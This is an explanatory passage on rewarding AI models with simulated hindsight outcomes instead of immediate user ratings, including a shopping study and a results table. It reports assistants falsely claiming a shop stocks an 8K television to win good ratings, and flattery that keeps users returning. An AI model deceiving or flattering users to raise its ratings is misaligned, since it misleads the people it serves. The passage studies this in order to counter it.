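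$$V_{\text{expected}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[U(s)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

$U(s)$ is how well the user's decision works out if the facts are $s$. In the first expression, the facts come from $b$, the user's beliefs after the conversation, so an assistant can raise the expression's value by making the user too optimistic. In the second, the facts come from $P$, a prediction made without reference to what the assistant said, so a false claim can't improve them.

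Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. In one task, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop doesn't have one. An assistant that claims the shop does have one gets a good rating at the end of the conversation. Under the new method, the simulated customer buys the television, discovers that it doesn't have 8K resolution, and only then rates the assistant. A larger language model played the customer and simulated the outcome.

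The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each person had a requirement and could buy one of three products or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable product's.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Average score | Regretted the purchase |
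|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The assistants are nearly tied on the first rating, so a developer who collected only that rating would have had no reason to prefer the one that left people much better off.

The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and a single fact decided whether each purchase was suitable. No single fact decides whether advice about a career or a relationship is good, and a simulated outcome could easily be wrong. An error in the simulation gives the assistant no reason to deceive the user, but it can still teach the assistant to give bad advice.

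Developers can also measure outcomes over a longer period of real use. Cursor does this to a modest extent by recording which edits stay in the code. This measure is harder to inflate with a pleasant tone than a user rating is, but a faulty edit can stay in the code for a long time if nobody notices the fault. The Composer team expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

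For chatbots, the usual long-term measure is whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that people whose share of replies with a Love reaction was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. They took this as support for using Love reactions as a reward. But people who already like chatbots may both react warmly and return, and a user may return to an assistant because it flatters them. The researchers left training on retention to future work because retention is hard to predict from a single reply.

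Measuring whether users benefit would require looking at their lives and work. Kulveit and colleagues propose doing this for learning by testing people's unaided skill before and after they work with an AI. OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update relies more on judgment. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when users in a trial prefer that model.
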